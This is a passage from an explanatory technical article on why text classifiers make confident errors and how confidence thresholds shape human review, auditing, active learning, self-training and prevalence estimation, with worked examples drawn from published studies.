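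The AG News results support only the weaker conclusion that a low ECE doesn't rule out heavy reliance on shortcuts. All five models had an ECE of 0.01 on these news topics, yet between 92% and 97% of their predictions counted as shortcut-based. Many of those shortcuts are reasonable cues, though. Bihani and Rayz count both "awesome" and the exclamation mark in "This is awesome!" as shortcuts. Relying on a word like "awesome" is a problem only in texts where it doesn't determine the label, and a test set with few such texts can't show how the classifier handles them.

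### Texts with no correct label

A classifier can assign a label to a text even when none of its labels fits. *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification* (Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a customer who asks an insurer to cover a hobby drone and receives an automated proposal for car insurance. The request resembles requests for car insurance, and softmax has no option for "none of these".

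The standard test for this problem is CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 purposes, such as transferring money or sending a text message, and 1,200 requests that fit none of these, such as "create a contact labeled mom" and "how are my sports teams doing". The unsupported requests are harder than the unfamiliar newsgroup topics that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, because they resemble the supported requests in style and often in subject.

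BERT correctly classified 96.2% of the supported requests in the test set, but a confidence threshold caught only 52.3% of the unsupported ones. The other 477 of 1,000 unsupported requests got a label that was certain to be wrong. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best overall on a validation set with 30 times as many supported requests as unsupported ones. This imbalance probably led to a low threshold. A higher one would catch more unsupported requests but also reject more supported ones.

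Adding a 151st label for unsupported requests is one remedy, but the label is hard to teach because its examples have little in common, so a new unsupported request may resemble none of them. With 100 training examples for this label, BERT caught 40.3% of unsupported requests, fewer than with the threshold. With 250 examples, it caught 59.2%.

Another remedy gives each label its own yes-or-no score, so that all the scores can be low at once. If a request produces logits of −3, −4 and −5, softmax still gives the top label a confidence of 0.67. Converting the top logit on its own, with 1 / (1 + exp(3)), gives 0.05. Separate scores don't ensure a low score for unfamiliar text, however. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this approach on CLINC150 with a very small version of BERT. It reports more overconfident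 errors with softmax than with one variant of the yes-or-no scores, but the basic version had trouble separating supported from unsupported requests at high confidence.

How well confidence identifies texts with an unknown label also depends on which labels the classifier was trained on. Van Landeghem and colleagues removed one label at a time from the training data of a convolutional network, then measured the correlation between confidence and whether a test text had one of the remaining labels. The correlation was 0.61 for news stories about company acquisitions, a topic they chose because it is distinct from the others. It was only 0.14 for neutral tweets, with positive and negative as the remaining labels, and 0.13 for films rated 5 out of 10. A neutral tweet should get a low score because it lies between positive and negative, but many positive and negative tweets get low scores too.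 Even when trained on every label, the classifier was right on only 57% of tweets and 41% of film ratings, compared with 93% of news stories, so low confidence was a much less distinctive sign of an unknown label for tweets and films.

### Whether confidence rises far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a well-known theorem that seems to imply that high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is unavoidable. The theorem applies to networks made of ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

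1. Take any input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. Because there are finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the gap between two labels' logits is αs + b, where s and b are constants for that direction and pair of labels.
3. Unless s is zero, the gap grows without limit, so the confidence in one label approaches 1.

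With two labels, s = 0.5 and b = 0, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because with a temperature of 3, an input three times as large reaches the same confidence.

The proof applies to piecewise linear networks with unbounded inputs. It also assumes that no two labels have the same slopes in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by scaling up random noise images until four image classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the classifiers. Most of the scaled images had impossible pixel values, but even after the researchers clipped those values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images had a confidence above 95%.

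The theorem doesn't apply directly to BERT. Text inputs can't be scaled up indefinitely, because they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and the model accepts only a limited number of them. BERT is also not piecewise linear, because it uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU and its attention layers multiply representations by weights that depend on the text.

Layer normalisation breaks the argument most directly. Transformers repeatedly shift and rescale each vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then apply a learned adjustment, so making a vector 20 times larger barely changes the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that even one such step keeps the expected output of certain networks bounded, however far an input lies from the training data. Without it, some training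 sets make the output grow without limit. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, so it only suggests that a fine-tuned transformer would behave similarly.

A limit on the logits gives little protection in practice because it can still allow a confidence very close to 1. A normalised vector with 768 entries has a length of about 28. If the weight vectors of two labels differ by a vector of length 0.5, the logit gap can reach 14, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.999999. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the training data. This addresses the problem in the theorem, but it doesn't address unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, because they aren't far from the training data.

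### When different texts look the same to the classifier

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the theorem is a misleading explanation of why softmax confidence fails. Images, text and audio all have bounded inputs, so unfamiliar examples are rarely just enlarged versions of familiar ones. They also note that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs moderately well, which would be hard to explain if confidence generally rose with distance from the training data.

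One explanation is that a deep network keeps the features that distinguish its training labels and discards the rest. An unrelated input usually has few of those features, or has them in unusual combinations, so its final vector is shorter or points in an unusual direction. Both effects tend to bring the logits closer together and lower the confidence. For example, a recipe might contain few of the features that a news classifier uses to distinguish sport, business and politics.

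The same filtering causes errors when an unfamiliar input does have the right features. Training a classifier to separate car insurance from home insurance doesn't require it to distinguish a request to insure a car from a request to insure a drone. If it maps both requests to the same final vector, any score computed from that vector must be the same for both.

Pearce and colleagues measured how much this overlap matters for images. They trained networks from scratch on each of five image collections and used the softmax probabilities to separate familiar images from those in the other four collections. The average AUROC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 percentage points below a perfect score. They attributed 7.4 of those points to overlap, and the other 4.2 to unfamiliar images landing in high-confidence regions and to familiar images that were ambiguous. With pretrained networks fine-tuned on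 five other collections, the average was 99.5% and overlap almost disappeared.

This is encouraging for fine-tuned transformers, which also start from pretrained features. But the unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases, such as a drone request among car insurance requests. The CLINC150 results show that pretraining didn't solve those cases for BERT.

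### Rare labels

A classifier can be confidently wrong about rare labels even if its probabilities are exactly right on average. Suppose 1% of the messages to a bank report fraud and 99% are ordinary questions. One phrase is 20 times as common in fraud reports as in ordinary questions. A message containing it is a fraud report with probability

(20 × 0.01) / (20 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.17.

The best prediction is "ordinary question", with a confidence of 0.83. That confidence is perfectly calibrated over all messages with this phrase. Yet the classifier mislabels every fraud report among them with 0.83 confidence, while it almost never mislabels ordinary questions so confidently. A threshold of 0.8 would accept all of these predictions, and the errors would all be on fraud reports, the label the bank probably cares about most.

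The confidence is also wrong if the mix of messages changes after training. If fraud reports rise to 10% of messages during an attack, a message containing the same phrase has a 0.69 probability of being a fraud report. A classifier trained on the old mix would still give "ordinary question" a probability of 0.83, although the correct probability is now 0.31.

A classifier may also never learn what distinguishes a rare label if it has too few examples. If only 20 of the training messages report fraud and none mentions a stolen phone, the classifier may mistake a new message about a stolen phone for an ordinary question about updating a number. Giving rare labels more weight in training can help the classifier find them, but it also changes the base rates that the probabilities reflect. This probably helps explain why calibration got worse when Henning and colleagues weighted rare news topics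 more heavily.

Overall scores can hide poor results on rare labels. Van Landeghem and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 48 news topics, some with only a few stories. It classified 92.9% of test stories correctly and had an ECE of 3.4%. Its F1 score was 0.92 when topics were weighted by size but only 0.72 when they were weighted equally, because it did worse on rare topics. They did not report confidence by topic, so it is unclear how confident the network was when it misclassified stories on those topics.

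Mild imbalance in the training data did little harm to BERT. Larson and colleagues cut the CLINC150 training data so that different purposes had 25, 50, 75 or 100 examples. BERT's accuracy on supported requests fell only from 96.2% to 95.9%, and the share of unsupported requests it caught barely changed. But the most common purposes had only four times as many examples as the rarest, whereas the bank's ordinary questions outnumber fraud reports 99 to 1.

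### Wrong and disputed reference labels

Some apparent confident errors are labeling mistakes in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed that about half were mistakes.

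Labelling mistakes matter most among the most confident predictions, where the classifier makes few errors of its own. Suppose the confident predictions have a true error rate of 1%, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong at random. The measured error rate will be about 4%, and the classifier will be right in three quarters of the apparent errors. If the training and test labels share systematic mistakes, the classifier may instead repeat those mistakes with high confidence, and those predictions will count as correct.

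Unsupported requests are particularly hard to label. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write requests outside the 150 purposes, only about 69% of the requests were outside them. Someone who knew all 150 purposes well had to check each request.

Careful annotators disagree on other texts because more than one label is reasonable. "The actor was helped by the judge" doesn't strictly rule out that the actor also helped the judge, but many readers would assume that didn't happen. An annotator could therefore label "The actor helped the judge" as a contradiction or as neither implied nor contradicted. McCoy and colleagues merged these two labels in HANS because the choice between them was often unclear.

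*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz, Plank and Fernández, 2022) argues that comparing confidence with the majority label is a poor test when annotators disagree. Suppose that, for each text in a collection, 60% of annotators would choose one label and 40% another. A classifier that gives those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 matches the annotators' judgements exactly. Measured against the majority label, it is always right but its confidence is only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4. A classifier that gives the majority label a probability of 1 has an ECE of zero, even though it misses the disagreement. The paper proposes comparing the classifier's probabilities with the spread of human judgements on each text, which requires several annotators per text.

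When annotators split 60/40 over the label for each text and one randomly chosen annotator provides it, a confidence of 0.6 in the more common label is well calibrated. 40% of the predictions then count as errors, and no classifier could avoid them. It therefore makes sense to ask several people to label a text, without seeing the prediction or the original label, before treating a confident error as a fault in the classifier.

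### Why these errors are hard to find

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, distinguish a model's "known unknowns", which it marks with low confidence, from its "unknown unknowns", which it gets wrong with high confidence. Organisations that send low-confidence cases to human reviewers routinely find the first kind. The second kind never reaches them, so the reviewers' corrections may make it seem that the classifier is wrong only when it is uncertain.

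Random checks of the accepted labels find confident errors slowly. If 50 of 10,000 accepted labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains one error on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Raising the threshold doesn't help much if the errors score as high as the correct predictions, as they did on HANS.

Attenberg and colleagues proposed rewarding people for finding cases a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. People can use knowledge the classifier lacks, such as a new slang term or a product the company has just started selling. The examples they find can reveal a weakness and serve as new training data. But people look for errors deliberately, so the number they find doesn't indicate how common such errors are in ordinary use.

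Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Horvitz (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used the fact that confident errors often come in groups with a common cause. Their method divides the confident predictions into groups of similar cases, has a person check some from each group, and directs further checks to the groups where errors turn up. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors above are among 200 messages about drones. Checking 20 of those messages would find four errors on average. The method works less well when the errors are scattered, or when the features used for grouping don't separate drones from cars.

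### Which errors another signal could reveal

A different score can detect a confident error only if it uses information that the softmax confidence does not capture. If a drone request and a car insurance request have the same final vector, no score computed from that vector alone can separate them. A score that compares the original wording or representations from earlier layers might still be able to separate them.

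Random variation between versions of a model may also cause confident errors. *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (2022) reports that the same unsupported request can produce completely different probability distributions under different random seeds, from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. One run might therefore be confident by chance, and comparing it with others would reveal the uncertainty.

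Disagreement between models is much less likely to reveal a shortcut that they all learned from the same data. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older networks with very different designs on MNLI. On pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, none of the four was right more than 3% of the time. The networks in an ensemble of these four would nearly always have agreed that the first sentence implied the second. A person can see the mistake from the text alone, but finding it takes examples or knowledge that the training set didn't supply.

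If annotators split 60 to 40 on texts of a certain kind, a confidence score could at least be trained to be low for all of them, though it couldn't predict which ones would count as errors. Sometimes the information needed to choose a label is outside the text. "It's gone up again" may be a complaint about a bill or good news about an investment, so two identical messages can need different labels. The previous message or the customer's account might show which label is right, but any score computed only from those four words would be the same in both cases.

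When an annotator accidentally clicks the wrong label, nothing in the text indicates the mistake, so no confidence score can predict it. The only way to find this kind of error is to check the label again.

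## What goes wrong when cases are selected by confidence

A confidence threshold determines which texts people review. The reviewed and unreviewed texts differ in error rate, and usually in subject and label, so what an organisation learns from one group is a poor guide to the other. How much harm this does depends on how the selected texts are then used.

### Sending doubtful cases to reviewers

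Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 texts and gets 800 wrong. The organisation accepts the labels of the 8,500 texts that pass the confidence threshold. Reviewers check the other 1,500 and correct every error they see.

| Texts | Number | Errors before review | Error rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,500 | 340 | 4% | 340 |
| Reviewed | 1,500 | 460 | 31% | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 340 |

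The threshold makes good use of the reviewers' time. If they had checked 1,500 texts at random, they would have found about 120 errors instead of 460. But their records don't include the 340 errors they never saw. Suppose customers start asking about a new product, and the error rate among the accepted texts doubles to 8%. The reviewers may still get 1,500 texts with 460 errors, so their monthly report would look the same.

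The only way to measure the errors among accepted texts is to check a random sample of them. Suppose the organisation draws 300 of the 8,500, has someone label them without seeing the classifier's answer, and finds that 12 of the classifier's labels are wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, with an exact 95% binomial interval from 2.1% to 6.9%. If the true rate were 6.9%, the probability of finding 12 or fewer errors in 300 would be only 2.5%, and if it were 2.1%, the probability of finding 12 or more would be the same. The interval corresponds to between 177 and 585 errors among the 8,500 accepted texts. The reviewers found 460 errors in the texts they checked, so by this estimate they caught between 44% and 72% of the total.

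This audit finds only 12 of the 340 hidden errors, so it is useful for estimating the error rate, not for correcting the errors. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. For example, 48 errors in 1,200 texts would give an interval of 3.0% to 5.3%. Even finding no errors in 300 checks would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, or about 100 errors.

The sample of accepted texts has to be random to show how common errors are. Checking the least confident ones, or the ones that customers complain about, would probably find more errors per hour but wouldn't show how common they are overall. Even a random sample can miss a high error rate in a small group of texts. If 2% of the accepted texts are in a particular dialect, an audit of 300 will contain about six of them, too few to notice that the classifier gets half of the texts in that dialect wrong.

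### Accepting confident labels automatically

Raising the threshold for automatic acceptance can improve average accuracy while lowering accuracy for a small group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, two of them text, in which some attribute often accompanies a label without determining it. They grouped examples by each combination of correct label and attribute, then tracked the accuracy of the worst group as they raised the threshold.

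| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | A support device in the image | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
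| MNLI | Inference between two sentences | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Jones and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the two text datasets, CivilComments and MNLI. On CivilComments, the worst group was usually toxic comments that mention a Christian identity. These made up 2,446 of the 269,038 training comments, and most other comments that mention Christianity are harmless. On MNLI, the worst group was usually pairs in which one sentence neither implies nor contradicts the other, but a negation word such as "never" suggests a contradiction.

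The MNLI figures show that a group can improve and still fall further behind. When coverage dropped from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst.

Some of this gap would arise even if the threshold treated all groups alike, so Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but draws them without regard to group. Suppose a threshold keeps 60% of a classifier's right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. In a group with 60% accuracy, the hypothetical classifier would keep 36 right and 8 wrong predictions out of every 100, so 82% of the accepted predictions would be right. Selection by softmax confidence did substantially worse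 than the hypothetical classifier for the worst groups.

### Why the average and a group can move in opposite directions

The explanation that Jones and colleagues give rests on the margin of a prediction, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With two labels, they measure confidence as half the gap between the logits. A value of 0 then corresponds to a softmax confidence of 0.5, a value of 1 to 0.88 and a value of 2 to 0.98. A threshold t accepts right predictions with a margin of at least t and wrong ones with a margin of −t or less. If F(m) is the share of predictions with a margin of at most m, the accuracy of the accepted ones is

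(1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t) + F(−t)).

Suppose the margins in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. At any confidence t, the ratio of right to wrong predictions is exp(2μt). This ratio grows with confidence when μ is positive, which means the classifier is right on more than half of the group. If the classifier is wrong on more than half, μ is negative and the ratio shrinks, so a higher threshold makes the accepted labels less accurate. Jones and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of symmetric distributions, including equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

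For example, 95% of the texts might come from a majority group with a mean margin of 1.5, and 5% from a minority group with a mean margin of −0.5.

| Softmax threshold | Coverage | Accuracy overall | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Minority's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 30.9% | 35% |
| 0.88 | 68% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 17.8% | 72% |
| 0.98 | 30% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 8.5% | 94% |

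Anyone who looks only at overall accuracy would choose the highest threshold, where the classifier misclassifies more than nine in ten of the minority texts it accepts.

The theorem fits CelebA, where the classifier was right on less than half of the worst group. It doesn't explain the rise and fall on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. There the classifier was right on more than half of the worst group, but the margins were lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors.

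Accuracy can fall in one of these groups even when the scores are well calibrated, because the group is defined partly by the correct label. Toxic comments that resemble harmless ones will get confident wrong labels even from a perfectly calibrated classifier, as the rare fraud reports did in the earlier bank example. The disparity still matters to the people who receive those comments.

Jones and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the training. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. The groups then had similar accuracies at full coverage, and the worst group's accuracy improved consistently as coverage fell. Two MNLI groups were exceptions at very low coverage, probably because of wrong reference labels. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples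 from those groups and found that 17 were mislabelled in the dataset.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training text, and many organisations don't have these labels. If a group can be identified when the classifier is in use, as the language of a message can, an organisation can instead measure accuracy and set a threshold separately for each group. That doesn't work for a group like toxic comments about Christianity, because identifying its members requires knowing which comments are toxic, which is what the classifier is meant to determine.

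The threshold also determines who gets an automatic answer. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can train a model to report low confidence for chosen groups of people while its overall performance stays high. The operator can then deny those people a service and present the denial as caution. Coverage by group is therefore worth publishing alongside accuracy by group.

### Choosing which texts to label

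In active learning, annotators label the texts the classifier is least confident about, because labelling texts it already handles should improve it little. But low-confidence texts may be garbled, ambiguous or unlike anything else in the collection, and labelling those also improves the classifier little.

In *To Softmax, or Not to Softmax*, Gonsior, Magino and colleagues (2022) found that choosing the texts with the lowest softmax confidence for labelling was often no better than choosing at random. Several earlier studies of transformers had found the same. They simulated the process with BERT and RoBERTa on seven datasets, covering news topics, film reviews, grammar and question types. Each simulation started with 25 labelled texts and revealed the labels of 25 more in each of 20 rounds. They repeated every simulation ten times from different starting texts, and measured the average test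 accuracy over the last five rounds.

Their remedy, uncertainty clipping, skips the 5% of texts with the lowest confidence and labels the next 25. In a pool of 8,000 texts, annotators would never see the bottom 400. Clipping improved average accuracy for most selection methods, including plain softmax confidence, with the largest gains on news topics and question types. But it badly hurt selection by entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the labels.

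Gonsior and colleagues interpret this to mean that many confidence measures are too good at finding outliers. That is plausible, but they inferred it mainly from the accuracy gains and from a small peak of very uncertain texts in some score distributions. They also chose the 5% by trying several values, so the benefit on a new dataset could be smaller.

None of the eight tested alternatives to softmax confidence was better for both BERT and RoBERTa, and most differences were marginal. Five of the seven datasets have only two labels, and with two labels temperature scaling can't change which texts have the lowest confidence. Any difference between temperature scaling and plain softmax on those datasets therefore comes from random variation in training.

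Uncertainty clipping does not address confident errors, because it discards only the most uncertain texts. If a classifier labels requests to insure a drone as car requests with high confidence, active learning will never select one for labeling. Developers can use part of the annotation budget to label randomly chosen texts, which gives such errors some chance of turning up. They also need a separate random test set, because accuracy measured on texts chosen for their low confidence would make the classifier look far worse than it is. In the review example, the classifier was wrong on 31% of the low-confidence texts but only 8% of all texts.

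### Training on the classifier's own labels

If developers used the 8,500 accepted texts from the review example for self-training, they would add 8,160 correct labels and 340 wrong ones to the training data. Even an error rate of 4% can do harm when the errors share a cause. Suppose 200 of them are drone requests labelled as car insurance. After training on them, the next version of the classifier labels drone requests as car insurance with even more confidence. Other drone requests that used to fall below the threshold now pass it and join the training data in the next round. The classifier's predictions match its own earlier labels more and more often, which developers could easily mistake for progress.

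In *LOPS*, Mekala, Dong and Shang (2022) measured the effect on text. They had no hand-labelled training texts, so they gave each topic about four typical words and labelled each document by the words it contained. On a collection of New York Times articles with 26 topics, 32% of these starting labels were wrong. They trained a classifier on the labels, added unlabelled articles that it scored above 0.6, and repeated this for five rounds. In each round, they compared several ways of choosing which labels to keep. The table gives the micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label.

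| Model | Every label kept | Random selection | Most confident labels | Labels learned earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.2 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 84.3 |
| XLNet | 77.4 | 76.6 | 38.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-2 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 80.4 |

All three selection methods kept the same number of labels. Keeping the most confident ones greatly lowered scores for BERT and for XLNet, another pretrained transformer, but made little difference for GPT-2. The effect also varied by model on newsgroup posts with 17 topics. BERT averaged 47.8 with the most confident labels, with a standard deviation of 23.5 between runs, compared with 71.4 for random selection. XLNet scored slightly higher with the most confident labels than with random selection.

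The experiment probably made selection by confidence look worse than it needs to be, because the classifier scored the same texts it had trained on and could have memorised their wrong labels. On a version of the news collection with five topics, BERT gave 60% of the wrong labels a probability above 0.9. Developers can avoid scoring memorised labels by scoring each text with a model trained on other texts.

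The random selection also took texts from every topic, but the selection by confidence ranked all topics together, so it left out almost all texts on rare topics. The starting labels for articles on abortion, gun control and the cosmos were all correct, yet almost none of these articles were selected, while 700 wrongly labelled articles on a common topic such as international business were. Selecting the most confident labels within each topic would keep the rare topics, but it wouldn't remove confident errors within a topic.

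The method that worked best keeps the labels that the classifier learns earliest. A label counts as learned once the classifier predicts it at the end of an epoch. Neural networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so Mekala and colleagues stopped training once the classifier had learned half of each topic's labels, and kept those. The method needs many texts. On a sample of only 2,613 newsgroup posts, it scored slightly lower than keeping all the labels.

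*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small model that reads images and text lost accuracy when it trained repeatedly on its own answers with confidence above 0.5. By contrast, *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that one self-training method for text lost only a little accuracy when up to 20% of the annotators' labels were wrong. But those wrong labels were random, and random mistakes partly cancel out. A classifier's confident errors are more dangerous because they tend to repeat the same mistake.

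### Estimating how common a label is

Researchers often care more about the share of texts with a label than about any single text. Dropping the low-confidence texts makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it can make the estimate of that share badly wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 posts are complaints about a hospital. Many are indirect or sarcastic, so the classifier gives low confidence scores to half of the complaints but only a tenth of the other posts.

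| | All 10,000 posts | The 8,200 posts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actual complaints | 2,000 (20.0%) | 1,000 (12.2%) |
| Posts labelled as complaints | 1,920 (19.2%) | 960 (11.7%) |
| Accuracy of the labels | 92.8% | 98.5% |

Dropping the doubtful posts raises the accuracy from 92.8% to 98.5% but lowers the estimated share of complaints from 19.2% to 11.7%, when the true share is 20%. Even perfect labels for the remaining posts would give an estimate of only 12.2%, because the threshold removes a larger proportion of complaints than of other posts.

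Keeping all the posts works better here, but partly by luck, because the classifier's errors nearly cancel. It missed 400 complaints and wrongly flagged 320 other posts. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) tested what happens in general when researchers treat a model's labels as correct. On a misinformation task, a language model labelled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9.0 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true share in only 0.6% of their simulations.

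Their correction needs a random sample with labels from experts. For each text i, let Q_i be 1 if the classifier labels it a complaint and 0 otherwise, and let Y_i be the expert's label in the same form. R_i is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and π_i is the chance that the text had of being in the expert sample. A simple version of the corrected share is

(1/n) Σ_i [Q_i + (R_i / π_i)(Y_i − Q_i)].

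This method starts from the classifier's count and adds an estimate of its net error. If the researchers choose 500 of the 10,000 posts at random, π_i is 0.05 and each error in the sample represents 20 in the collection. The sample should contain about 20 missed complaints and 16 false alarms. The correction is 20 × (20 − 16) / 10,000, or 0.8 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 19.2% to 20.0%.

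With only 100 expert labels, the method of Egami and colleagues reduced the average error on the misinformation task from 9.0 points to about zero, and 96.2% of its confidence intervals contained the true share. Individual estimates still had a root-mean-square error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points for the expert labels alone. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the classifier is, but a better classifier makes it more precise. In the hospital example, adding the classifier's labels to the 500 expert labels would reduce the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.2 points.

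The correction works only if every text had a known, nonzero chance of getting an expert label. Texts that researchers drop for low confidence have no chance. For the same reason, researchers can't use the corrections from a human review queue, where the confident texts had no chance of review.

Confidence can still guide which texts experts label, as long as every text has a nonzero chance of selection. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) train a small model to predict a label's expected squared error from its confidence. They make each text's chance of selection proportional to the square root of that prediction, then apply a correction like the one above.

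In the hospital example, the classifier is wrong on 33% of the posts below the threshold and 1.5% of those above it. If the researchers knew these error rates, the rule would assign about 256 of the 500 expert labels to the 1,800 doubtful posts and 244 to the 8,200 confident ones. Each error found among the doubtful posts would count about 7 times, and each one found among the confident posts about 34 times. The standard error would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 points with no extra labels.

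Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on politeness, views on global warming and political bias, with labels and stated confidence from GPT-4o. With 500 human labels, their estimates were as precise as estimates from 650 to 2,100 human labels alone. When they used GPT-4o's labels without correction, their 90% confidence intervals contained the reference value in 0% to 90% of trials. The 0% came from the global warming task, where the uncorrected estimate was in the wrong direction even though GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators more than on the other tasks.

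If texts are chosen by confidence and the scores are misleading, experts may rarely check the texts with the most errors, and the few errors they do find there get very large weights. The estimate stays right on average but can become less precise than one from a uniform random sample. Gligorić and colleagues limit this loss of precision by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels, down to none. This ensures that using the labels doesn't make the estimate less precise, but a poor choice of texts still can.

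### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An audit measures the error rate at a threshold an organisation already uses. An organisation can also use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a procedure that chooses one given a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and a small allowed probability δ of exceeding it.

1. Label a random sample of texts by hand, and sort them by the classifier's confidence.
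2. Try the confidence in the middle of the list as the threshold. Count the accepted texts and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. With x errors among m accepted texts, this is the rate b that solves Σ_j C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ′, with j running from 0 to x. C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of m.
4. If the limit is below the maximum, try a lower threshold to accept more texts. Otherwise, try a higher one. Keep halving the range in this way.

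For 12 errors among 300 accepted texts, the upper limit on the error rate is 6.4% if δ′ is 0.05. But trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best would favour lucky results. To correct for this, the procedure sets δ′ to δ divided by the number of thresholds it tries. For a sample of 1,000 texts, it tries 10 thresholds, which reduces δ′ to 0.005 and raises the limit to 7.9%. If the maximum allowed error rate is 5%, the procedure would have to try a higher threshold.

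Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on photographs in ten categories, using about 5,000 to choose the threshold and 5,000 others to check it. They set δ to 0.001. With a maximum error rate of 2%, the classifier accepted 84.7% of the test photographs and was wrong on 1.5% of those. With a maximum of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and was wrong on 4.9%. The measured error rate stayed below the calculated limit for all six maximums they tried.

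The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, or even scores that rank errors well. Poor ranking lowers coverage, and sometimes no threshold will reach the target. This would happen with a low maximum error rate on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT's accuracy barely changed with the threshold. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all accepted texts. In the example with a 5% minority, a threshold of 0.98 could pass a test for at most 2% errors while the classifier mislabels more than 90% of the minority texts it accepts.

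Conformal prediction gives each text a set of labels, rather than accepting or rejecting a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version gives each of, say, 999 hand-labelled texts a score of 1 minus the classifier's probability for its correct label, then takes the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new text includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A news story with probabilities of 0.84 for sport, 0.11 for business and 0.04 for politics gets only sport. One with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 gets both sport and business.

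If we accept every text whose set has a single label, more than 10% of those labels can be wrong, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all texts. Suppose there are two labels, and 300 of 1,000 texts get both. Those sets can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the other 700 texts, an error rate of 14%. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a related method that controls the error rate among accepted cases. The method tests candidate thresholds with an exact binomial bound, much like the procedure above, and the paper demonstrates it on photographs.

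### Why the guarantee lapses when the texts change

All these guarantees assume that the hand-labelled texts represent later texts. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure requires both sets of texts to be drawn independently from the same distribution. As Rabanser explains, conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means the order of the texts carries no information. A new product, a news event or a change in customers breaks either assumption.

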